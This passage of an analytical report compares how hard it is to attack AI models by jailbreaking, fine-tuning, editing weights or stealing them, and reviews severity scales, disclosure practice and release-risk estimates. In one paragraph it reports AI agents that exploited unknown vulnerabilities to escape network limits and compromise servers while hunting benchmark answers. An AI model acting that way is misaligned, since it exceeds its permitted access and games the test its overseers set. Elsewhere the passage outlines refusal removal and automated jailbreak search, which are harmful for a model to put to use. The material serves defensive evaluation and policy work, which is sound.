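| Weight edit, open-weight, very large model | The altered model | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The score drops most for stolen weights, from 42 to 7. Like a master key shared by every smart card, the weights have to be stolen only once if the thief publishes them. If the thief keeps them, the next attacker has to steal them again and the score stays at 42.

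All the reuse scores fall in Common Criteria's lowest band, including the scores for an attack that needs 18 processors and one that needs only a copied prompt, so the bands are nearly useless for comparing reused attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had a similar problem with four other scales. The individual factors are more informative here because they show that equipment is the main obstacle to using the largest altered models. That obstacle disappears if a company runs the altered model for paying customers, who need only an account.

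The objection about tools doesn't apply to discovery, because somebody has to make the first tool. The scores need two tables because a single ranking would either average the two situations or cover only one.

### Why every score needs a date

An attack's cost also changes after discovery, rising or falling depending on the release. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026: *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Once the provider of a hosted model fixes a shared prompt, its reuse score of 1 no longer applies, and the attacker has to discover a new one. A shared prompt may stay useful longer if the person who found it is afraid to report it.

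Nobody can force a fix onto copies of an open-weight model, so the scores for an existing model mostly fall as people publish better tools. A newer model might still score higher than an older one. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this by editing the older and newer releases in five pairs of open-weight models, using the same tool and number of search trials for each.

After edits that removed refusal directions, the rate at which the newer models still refused harmful requests ranged from 1 percentage point below the older models' rate to 37 points above it. With a newer method that adjusts the weights without looking for a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Young used an automated judge that nobody had checked against human labels on edited models, and ran the newer method only once per model. Still, the results vary enough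 that an evaluator shouldn't assume the next release will be harder to edit.

Some scores will change on a known date. When OpenAI closes its fine-tuning platform to its last customers on 6 January 2027, the discovery score for a new fine-tuning attack will rise from 11 to 42 for any OpenAI model that nobody else offers for fine-tuning. An undated score would soon mislead readers because it would be too high or too low.

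### Comparing attacks without adding points

The objection that the points are arbitrary is valid for the totals, because a different set of points can reverse the order of two attacks. But an evaluator can compare many attacks without adding up their points.

Attack A is easier than attack B if it requires no more than B on any factor and less on at least one. This rule gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of attacks and leaves others unranked. The ranking depends only on the order of the levels, so changing their point values doesn't affect it as long as the levels stay in the same order.

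Take fine-tuning an open-weight model and fine-tuning a hosted model through its provider. Both take up to a week, public knowledge and standard equipment. The open-weight attack needs less expertise and carries no risk of losing an account, so it is easier. Suppose an evaluator multiplies expertise by a weight *w*<sub>E</sub> and opportunity by *w*<sub>O</sub>. The hosted attack's total is then higher by

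3*w*<sub>E</sub> + 4*w*<sub>O</sub>,

which is positive whatever positive weights the evaluator picks. An evaluator who thought that a proficient person could get past the provider's checks would reach the same ranking, because the difference in opportunity would remain.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the more fundamental weakness, since fine-tuning attacks threaten any model that customers can fine-tune. The scores support part of this argument, because a fine-tuning service makes a hosted model much easier to attack. But the provider's checks and its ability to close accounts still make the attack harder than on open weights.

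The partial order doesn't rank every pair. Consider an attacker who wants help from a very capable model and could either jailbreak a well-guarded hosted one or edit a very large open-weight one. The jailbreak needs more time and more opportunity, while the edit needs more equipment. With weights *w*<sub>T</sub> for time and *w*<sub>Q</sub> for equipment, the jailbreak's total minus the edit's total is

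3*w*<sub>T</sub> + 4*w*<sub>O</sub> − 4*w*<sub>Q</sub>.

Both attacks need the same amount of expertise and knowledge, so those terms cancel out. The remaining difference can be positive or negative, so the order of the two attacks depends on the weights.

| Weights | Jailbreak | Weight edit | Easier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General table | 14 | 11 | Weight edit |
| Smart-card table, discovery points | 11 | 10 | Weight edit |
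| General table, time counted double | 18 | 12 | Weight edit |
| General table, equipment counted double | 14 | 15 | Jailbreak |
| General table, opportunity ignored | 10 | 11 | Jailbreak |

The two official sets of points give the same order, but it reverses if equipment counts double or opportunity is ignored. Different weights suit different attackers. A student with no money for processors would find the jailbreak easier, as might a criminal with many stolen accounts, while a researcher whose university owns the processors would find the edit easier. An evaluator who reports only one order is choosing which attacker to consider, perhaps unintentionally.

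Better evidence could change the ranking as much as different weights could. For example, if the jailbreak takes a specialist only a few hours, it totals 10 under the general table's weights, which is lower than the edit's 11.

The nine attacks in the discovery table form 36 pairs, of which the partial order ranks 29. One pair is equal on every factor. The other six each compare an attack on a hosted model with a change to an open-weight model. In these pairs, working on open weights lets the attacker avoid the provider but requires more time, skill or equipment. The ranking depends on someone judging the level of each factor correctly.

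### When AI supplies the skill

AI systems can now do some of the work that the expertise scores assume a person does. In some attacks, language models write and refine the prompts. Wu and colleagues describe these as the most adaptable and scalable attacks that need no internal access, although they depend on the quality of the helper model. The helper can be cheaper than its target. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) describes an inexpensive open-weight model that automatically proposes and tests attacks on a more capable hosted model.

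The effect could be greatest on theft, which starts with the highest expertise score. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether AI agents could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120 within a two-hour limit. Switching the defences on reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero.

In July 2026, according to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get around network restrictions. They then compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's servers. The agents were looking for answers to a benchmark, but someone stealing model weights would need many of the same skills.

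*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents don't need to be experts, because each attempt costs so little that attackers can afford to fail repeatedly. The argument is most convincing when failures have no consequences, such as when the attacker works on their own machine. A failed break-in may alert the company that holds the weights, and the attacker may lose an account after a failed jailbreak. The attacker also needs an agent that will cooperate, so an attacker without one may have to break another model's safeguards first.

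We can test how much the ranking depends on skill by assuming first that AI removes the need for human expertise, and then that it also cuts the time required to less than a day.

| Attack (discovery) | Original total | Without expertise | Without expertise or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, hosted, weak safeguards | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak, hosted, strong safeguards | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | 11 | 5 | 4 |
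| Any attack that starts with theft | 42 | 34 | 21 |
| Jailbreak, open-weight | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, open-weight | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering or weight edit, open-weight | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight edit, open-weight, very large model | 11 | 5 | 4 |

The differences between attacks on ordinary open-weight models disappear, so the objection is right about those attacks. Theft remains much harder than any other attack, because the attacker still needs inside information, long access to the company's systems and the machines to run the model. Access and equipment would then account for nearly all of the ranking.

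This is an extreme case. Agents might also uncover inside information, which would lower the theft score further, but defenders can use agents too, which would raise it. A practical response is to score the skill a person needs when using the AI tools available on the scoring date, and to name those tools. The cost of running them belongs under equipment.

### The cheapest path

Attackers can take whichever route is easiest for them, as in an attack tree, so the average difficulty of attacking a model is a poor measure of how safe it is.

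For two hosted models without fine-tuning, one with strong safeguards and one with weak safeguards, three of the four attacks require theft and score 42. The jailbreak scores 14 on the first model and 4 on the second. The averages are 35 and 32.5, which makes the models look almost equally secure. The minimums, 14 and 4, reflect the difference that an attacker would notice.

The same reasoning applies to defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that tamper-resistant training methods such as TAR are vulnerable to simpler attacks that involve no training. Such a defence could raise the fine-tuning score from 4 to 20 and still leave the model's minimum score at 3. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the fine-tuning sufficiently laborious. Even if a developer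 manages that, the simpler attacks limit the benefit.

An attacker stopped by one model's safeguards can also look for another model that will help, as Timm and colleagues point out. The relevant minimum therefore covers every available model good enough for the attacker's purpose, not only the one under evaluation.

The objection rules out averages, but a single minimum is also flawed because the easiest attack depends on the attacker. Evaluators can instead list every attack that no other attack beats under the partial order. For an attacker choosing between a well-guarded hosted model and a very large open-weight one, the list would include both the jailbreak and the weight edit.

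### Whether the attack gets anything useful

Jailbreaking is easier than editing an open-weight model, according to the discovery scores, yet people have published thousands of edited and fine-tuned models. One reason is that the scores only count effort until the attack first works, while an edited model keeps answering without further work. Another is that some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate. Two attacks with similar scores may therefore produce very different results.

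Compliance can also rise much faster than useful ability. Young cites an experiment in which removing one direction from a model raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Similarly, fine-tuning through a provider scores lower than jailbreaking a well-guarded model, but providers often don't offer their best models for fine-tuning, so someone who needs the best model's abilities often can't fine-tune instead of jailbreaking.

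This objection is valid, and changing the weights can't answer it, because none of the five factors measures what the attacker gets. Before scoring the effort, the evaluator has to decide what result an attack must produce, such as detailed and accurate answers to most questions in one field. The evaluator then excludes attacks that can't produce that result.

Suppose an attacker wants expert help with dangerous biology, and the developer of an open-weight model kept that material out of the training data. A jailbreak, steering vector or weight edit can't supply the missing facts, so only fine-tuning remains in the ranking. Its score of 4 no longer applies, because the attacker also has to pay for the documents and expert help that O'Brien's team described. The attacker might find it easier to jailbreak a hosted model that has the knowledge, even one with strong safeguards.

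## How do severity scales combine effort with harm?

Severity scales for jailbreaks score both what the attacker gains and how much effort the jailbreak takes. Several leading AI companies began drafting a shared scale in June 2026, after the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

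A report from Amazon claiming to have jailbroken Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities alarmed the Trump administration, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities the company had seen as minor and already known, and says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from Anthropic.

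Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on harder problems than the ones Amazon tried. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, though it had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

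The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

During the suspension, Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, describes a proof that supports this argument. The proof, by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, shows that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. But it doesn't show how hard the remaining prompts are to find or how much damage they could do. Developers and governments need some way to judge both.

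### Four axes

Anthropic is drafting its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
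|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks, targets or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
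| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain and breadth describe the possible harm. Capability gain, often called uplift, also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbreak produces ten possible exploits and only one works, the attacker needs enough expertise to pick it out, so the score is lower. The scale therefore accounts for part of the jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured.

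Ease of weaponization corresponds to reuse cost because it assumes the attacker already has what Anthropic calls the recipe. It covers skill at using language models, while capability gain covers skill at hacking. A jailbreak might require great skill at prompting but produce output any hacker could use, or the reverse. Attack potential combines both skills in a single expertise factor.

Discoverability corresponds to the effort needed to discover a technique only until someone publishes it. A jailbreak that took a specialist six months to find would score 0 while it stayed secret and get the full score once it was on a public forum.

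Secrecy is a less reliable barrier than difficulty. A trusted researcher can keep a simple jailbreak confidential, but that doesn't stop someone else from finding it the next day. An evaluator should ask how hard the technique would be to find again, not just who knows it now. One team's failure to find a jailbreak may not show that finding one is hard. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one has since gotten the model to help with cyberattacks.

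Unlike attack potential, the effort scores give more points to easier attacks. Ease of weaponization counts human work, so an automated search costing $5,000 in computing could score as high as one costing $50. The scale has no separate score for access because it is designed for people who can already send prompts to the model.

### From four scores to one level

The evaluator scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the evaluator adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The final level can be higher than the provisional one but never lower.

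Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise the level:

- a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software;
- the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness;
- the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other known weaknesses.

Adding scores for harm and effort may seem even more arbitrary than adding the points for attack potential, which at least all measure effort. One possible justification comes from logarithms. Suppose the severity of a jailbreak, *S*, is the product of its capability gain *G*, breadth *B*, ease of weaponization *E* and discoverability *D*. Then

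log *S* = log *G* + log *B* + log *E* + log *D*.

If each point represents a threefold increase in one of these quantities, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, so a jailbreak with two more points than another would be nine times as severe. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit but doesn't give this derivation.

The same reasoning explains why capability gain needs a special rule. A jailbreak that works on one vulnerability has a breadth of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it can reasonably score 0 for breadth and still be serious. But if the capability gain is zero, the product is zero, and no finite number of points can represent that.

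This justification works only if a point on each axis represents about the same increase in risk, an assumption that needs evidence. If a jailbreak becomes one point easier to use and one point harder to find, its total stays the same, but a criminal group that already has the technique would care only about the first change. As with attack potential, publishing the separate scores would let readers see which attackers a jailbreak helps.

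### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging tool that many Java programs use. It became public in December 2021 and received the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). Anthropic illustrates the CJS scale by imagining someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find this vulnerability at different times.

Two of the three scenarios are set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak gives the attacker a new capability, so its severity is high. The third scenario is set today, when every scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does essentially the same thing in all three.

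A vulnerability rated CJS-0 can still be harmful. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Log4Shell's score was still 0.976 in February 2024, more than two years after its discovery, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*, a guide to deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. Attackers were very likely to exploit the flaw, but they didn't need a jailbroken model to find it.

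If Anthropic's tests were right, the outputs in Amazon's report would also score at or near zero for capability gain. The government could challenge that score by showing that the same technique found something that other tools couldn't. Debating the score is more useful than debating whether a jailbreak exists, because further tests could settle the disagreement.

A jailbreak's severity rating depends heavily on which tools count as already available. For example, five hosted models might each refuse to find a certain vulnerability but find it when jailbroken. If the comparison includes the other four jailbroken models, every developer can rate its own jailbreak as CJS-0, even though attackers could not get this help anywhere if all five safeguards worked. A fairer comparison would include only what attackers can get without breaking another developer's safeguards, as Anthropic did in its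 statement when it noted that other models found the flaws without a bypass.

A jailbreak's severity score also falls when competitors release more capable models with weak safeguards. The lower score would be correct for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would mislead a government trying to tell whether overall danger was rising, since attackers would have more help available than before.

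### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS and names three factors: capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These resemble Anthropic's first three axes. Discoverability is not listed separately, though ease of deployment might include it if defined broadly. If discoverability is not included, publishing a secret jailbreak would not change its rating.

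The proposal also comes from an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, rather than from one company and its partners. One of the Forum's reports lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Wider support would make it easier to compare these companies' ratings. But the list doesn't include DeepSeek, Moonshot or xAI, whose models FAR.AI jailbroke with little effort.

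### A score without effort

0DIN, which pays bounties for new jailbreaks, uses a scale that ignores both effort and uplift. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested companies whose models the technique breaks, and *BM* is the share of tested models it breaks. *RT*, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which it works. *FD*, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. A technique that breaks models from 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers with an average quality of 80% scores 6.95.

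The framework has five standard tests. Four check whether the model gives details about making illegal drugs or weapons, and the fifth checks how much of the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book it reproduces. The fifth test shows whether a copyright safeguard has failed, but a scale based on uplift would score that failure at zero because anyone can get the chapter from a library.

The JEF gives higher scores to techniques that work on more models, so it can favour attacks on weak ones. If 0DIN's tests covered at most 5 companies and 31 models, a jailbreak that worked only on Claude Fable 5, but on every subject and with perfect answers, would score 6.5. A jailbreak with 80% quality that worked on 20 weaker models from the other four companies would score 8.4. The CJS scale might reverse the order, since Fable 5 could help an attacker do things that the weaker models can't. 0DIN partly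 limits the effect of easy targets by requiring a technique to work on at least one model outside Grok, Mistral and Command R, which it considers too prone to breaking their own rules.

The two companies need different information. 0DIN has to decide which submissions to pay for, and a formula based on test results is quick to apply and easy for researchers to check. The formula would be a poor way to decide whether to suspend a model, because it may give the same score to a jailbreak that anyone can copy and one that only its inventor can operate.

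| Scale | What the attacker gets | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | Not scored | Time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity, equipment |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Capability gain, breadth | Ease of weaponization, discoverability |
| Frontier Model Forum's proposal | Capability gains, scope | Ease of deployment |
| JEF | Companies and models affected, range of subjects, quality of answers | Not scored |

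### Severity and actual use

CVSS severity scores can mislead people who use them to set priorities. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing vulnerabilities by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC, which accounts for whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability.

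The CJS axes have the same gap, because they estimate what attackers could do with a jailbreak, not whether anyone is using it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A widely used jailbreak of moderate severity may need attention before a more severe one that nobody has used.

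Developers of hosted models can find out whether a jailbreak is being used more easily than most software companies can learn of attacks on their products, because customers' requests pass through the developers' own servers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. It also considers use in its plans for responding to them. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. But scoring use only at that extreme wouldn't help a developer choose between less severe cases.

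Severity also depends on where an organisation uses the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems by itself than in a customer service chatbot. The developer may not know which systems a customer has connected. Customers could adjust the score themselves, as CVSS allows, but Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, since few organisations did so with CVSS.

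### Who assigns the score?

Developers usually decide how severe a jailbreak of their own model is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that they have a reason to choose a low score, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. A written record of a serious weakness might also help someone sue the company. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. In its experience, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity and decide for themselves how quickly to respond.

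Outsiders often can't check the result. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must sign confidentiality agreements to take part, and the companies grade submissions using criteria the researchers can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

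Confidentiality agreements can also make a jailbreak look less severe than it is. Anthropic's scale gives 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret. But many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and the agreements don't clearly allow the researcher to warn the other companies. Secrecy then protects the first company while it prepares a fix, but the others remain exposed to anyone who finds the technique independently.

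Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids some of these problems. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but the programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want similar ones for other dangerous subjects, with independent experts to hear appeals. They eventually want an outside organisation to grade reports and coordinate fixes, as CERT/CC has done for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

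Researchers have an interest in the score too, because a more severe finding brings them more attention and sometimes more money. Independent graders would help with bias on either side, but they would still need the developer's cooperation, since only the developer can see how customers have used a jailbreak or compare the jailbroken model with a less restricted version.

The industry may keep control of its own standards for now. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer a group with broader membership, such as OWASP, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System already covers many kinds of AI flaw. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern about companies setting their own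 standards is reasonable, since customers would also doubt a software company that designed the test for its own products.

### Attacks that don't use prompts

Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model, so the CJS scale doesn't score fine-tuning, steering or weight edits. This limit is sensible for a company that keeps its weights private and mostly needs to sort reports from users, but it would be a serious omission in an industry-wide standard, because an edited open-weight model can give harmful help without a jailbreak.

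Some of the axes would carry over to a very large open-weight model that somebody has edited to stop refusing and then published. It would score high for breadth, because it answers almost any request, and for discoverability, because anyone can download it. The developer can't fix the copies, which is already one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level. The score for ease of weaponization would be misleading, though, because the edited model needs no clever prompting but takes a lot of hardware to run, and the scale doesn't score equipment.

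Capability gain would also be difficult to judge because it depends on what is already available. The first unrestricted model with a certain ability might score high, but every later one would score low. Each new release could then look harmless even if it was cheaper to run and many more people could use it.

Attacks on open weights already affect scores on the CJS scale indirectly. Once an edited model is widely available, it counts as an existing tool, which lowers the capability gain of any jailbreak that makes a hosted model do the same thing. An evaluator who used only this scale would rate the hosted model's jailbreaks as less severe but would never score the weight edit that caused the change.

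## What should the ranking change in release decisions?

Developers have to choose a form of release before most attackers have had a chance to try the model. The ranking can help them if they work out, for each form of release, the cheapest path to harmful help, which attackers could afford that path, and how much the help would add to what those attackers can already do. These combine into a simple estimate:

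expected harm per year = *N* × *s* × *u* × *H*

*N* is the number of attackers who try in a year, and *s* is the share of them who can meet the requirements of the cheapest path. The uplift, *u*, is how much the model's help adds to an attacker's chance of success, and *H* is the harm from one success.

The ranking mainly informs *s*. A model can still be safe to release when its safeguards are very cheap to bypass, if its help is worth little to an attacker, and it may be too dangerous even when bypassing them is expensive, if the few attackers who can afford it could do enormous damage. A student and a state agency differ on all these factors, so a developer has to make the estimate separately for each type of attacker and add up the results.

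### An invented example

Suppose a company has a model that is good at exploiting software flaws. It can offer the model through a well-guarded service or publish the weights. Each successful attack does $10 million of damage. All the numbers here are invented.

| Attackers | Number who try | Uplift | Share able, hosted | Share able, open-weight | Expected harm, hosted | Expected harm, open-weight |
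|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 60% | $1 million | $30 million |
| Criminal groups | 50 | 4% | 20% | 90% | $4 million | $18 million |
| State teams | 5 | 2% | 100% | 100% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total | | | | | $6 million | $49 million |

On the hosted service, 20 of the 1,000 amateurs find or obtain a working jailbreak. The model's help raises each one's chance of a successful attack by half a percentage point, which adds 0.1 successful attacks and $1 million of damage a year. If the weights are public, 600 amateurs can run an edited copy, which adds 3 successful attacks and $30 million of damage a year.

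Publishing the weights raises total expected harm about eightfold. Criminal groups account for two-thirds of the expected harm from the hosted service, while amateurs account for about three-fifths of the expected harm from open weights. The state teams don't affect the choice because they can get the model's help either way.

The figure for the hosted service depends on how quickly the company fixes jailbreaks. Suppose somebody posts one that any amateur can copy, and the share of amateurs who can get help jumps to 60% until the company blocks it. If blocking it takes a month, the average share over the year rises from 2% to 6.8%, and the expected harm from amateurs rises from $1 million to $3.4 million. If the company never blocks it, the expected harm reaches $30 million a year, the same as for open weights.

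Real estimates would be much rougher. If a developer's guesses for *N*, *s* and *u* could each be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 27. Comparing two forms of release is more reliable, because any factor that is the same for both cancels out. For the amateurs in the example, only *s* changes, so open weights do 30 times as much harm whatever the other values are. But the other factors may change too. For example, *N* could be higher for open weights, because some people who would use a private copy won't risk typing the same request into a monitored service.

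### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the risk from a hosted model by testing its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer wants to show that the expected harm from its assistant stays below a set threshold.

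The attackers in this safety case are novices, people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would probably make. Red-team members then try to get the protected assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards. The developer can then plot a curve for each red-team member, showing how the number of requests answered changes with the time spent getting around safeguards.

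Testers keep their accounts throughout, since repeated bans would make the results erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account. A separate team measures how long that takes.

The next step is to work out how much the safeguards slow an attack down. Let *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) be a novice's chance of success after spending time *t* with the unprotected assistant, and *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) the chance with the protected one. A novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. If getting around the safeguards for those requests takes an additional time *E*(*r*), then

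*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose a novice makes 60 requests at two a day, which takes 30 days without safeguards. If the safeguards add 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then. If half of all novices would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, the safeguards stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise have finished.

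The developer then calculates the yearly risk as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the damage from each success, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The assistant's contribution is the value of *R* with the protected assistant minus its value with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second value uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.) In terms of the simpler rule, *a* and *D* correspond to *N* and *H*, and the integral does the work of *s* and *u*.

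The developer also commits to keep testing after release and to fix any problem within a month, restricting access if necessary. The red team can search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as real attackers would. The developer buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to use the answers. The argument would fail for a harm that requires only a few answers or a few days. They leave that problem open and describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain values.

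The same argument doesn't work for open weights, which the paper leaves out of scope. Removing a model's refusals takes a few hours at most, and after that the attacker can ask any number of questions. *E*(*r*) would therefore be small and hardly grow with *r*. The developer also couldn't keep its promise to correct problems within a month.

The safety case builds on recommendations from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where some of the paper's authors work. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

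1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, ideally naming the attackers and any assumptions about them.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep the other measures working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, with help from outside testers.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
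5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the release.

The ranking is most useful in the first step. Testers could check a requirement to stop a novice with $30,000 from getting useful help within three months, and they would know when to stop testing, whereas no test could show that safeguards meet a requirement to "prevent cyberattacks". The principles don't cover measures against theft of the weights, so a developer needs to assess that path separately.

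### Testing the model that attackers will have

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use, ban users, fix the model or recall it, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. The safeguards that remain can be very weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

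The developer of an open-weight model should therefore test the version that attackers will use. A low rate of harmful answers from the original model is weak evidence of safety if someone can remove its refusals for a few dollars.

OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

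They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they used 264 challenges from hacking contests.

The main comparison was with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, to create known biological threats.

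| Area | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Cybersecurity | Worse on every test that any model could do | Not tested |

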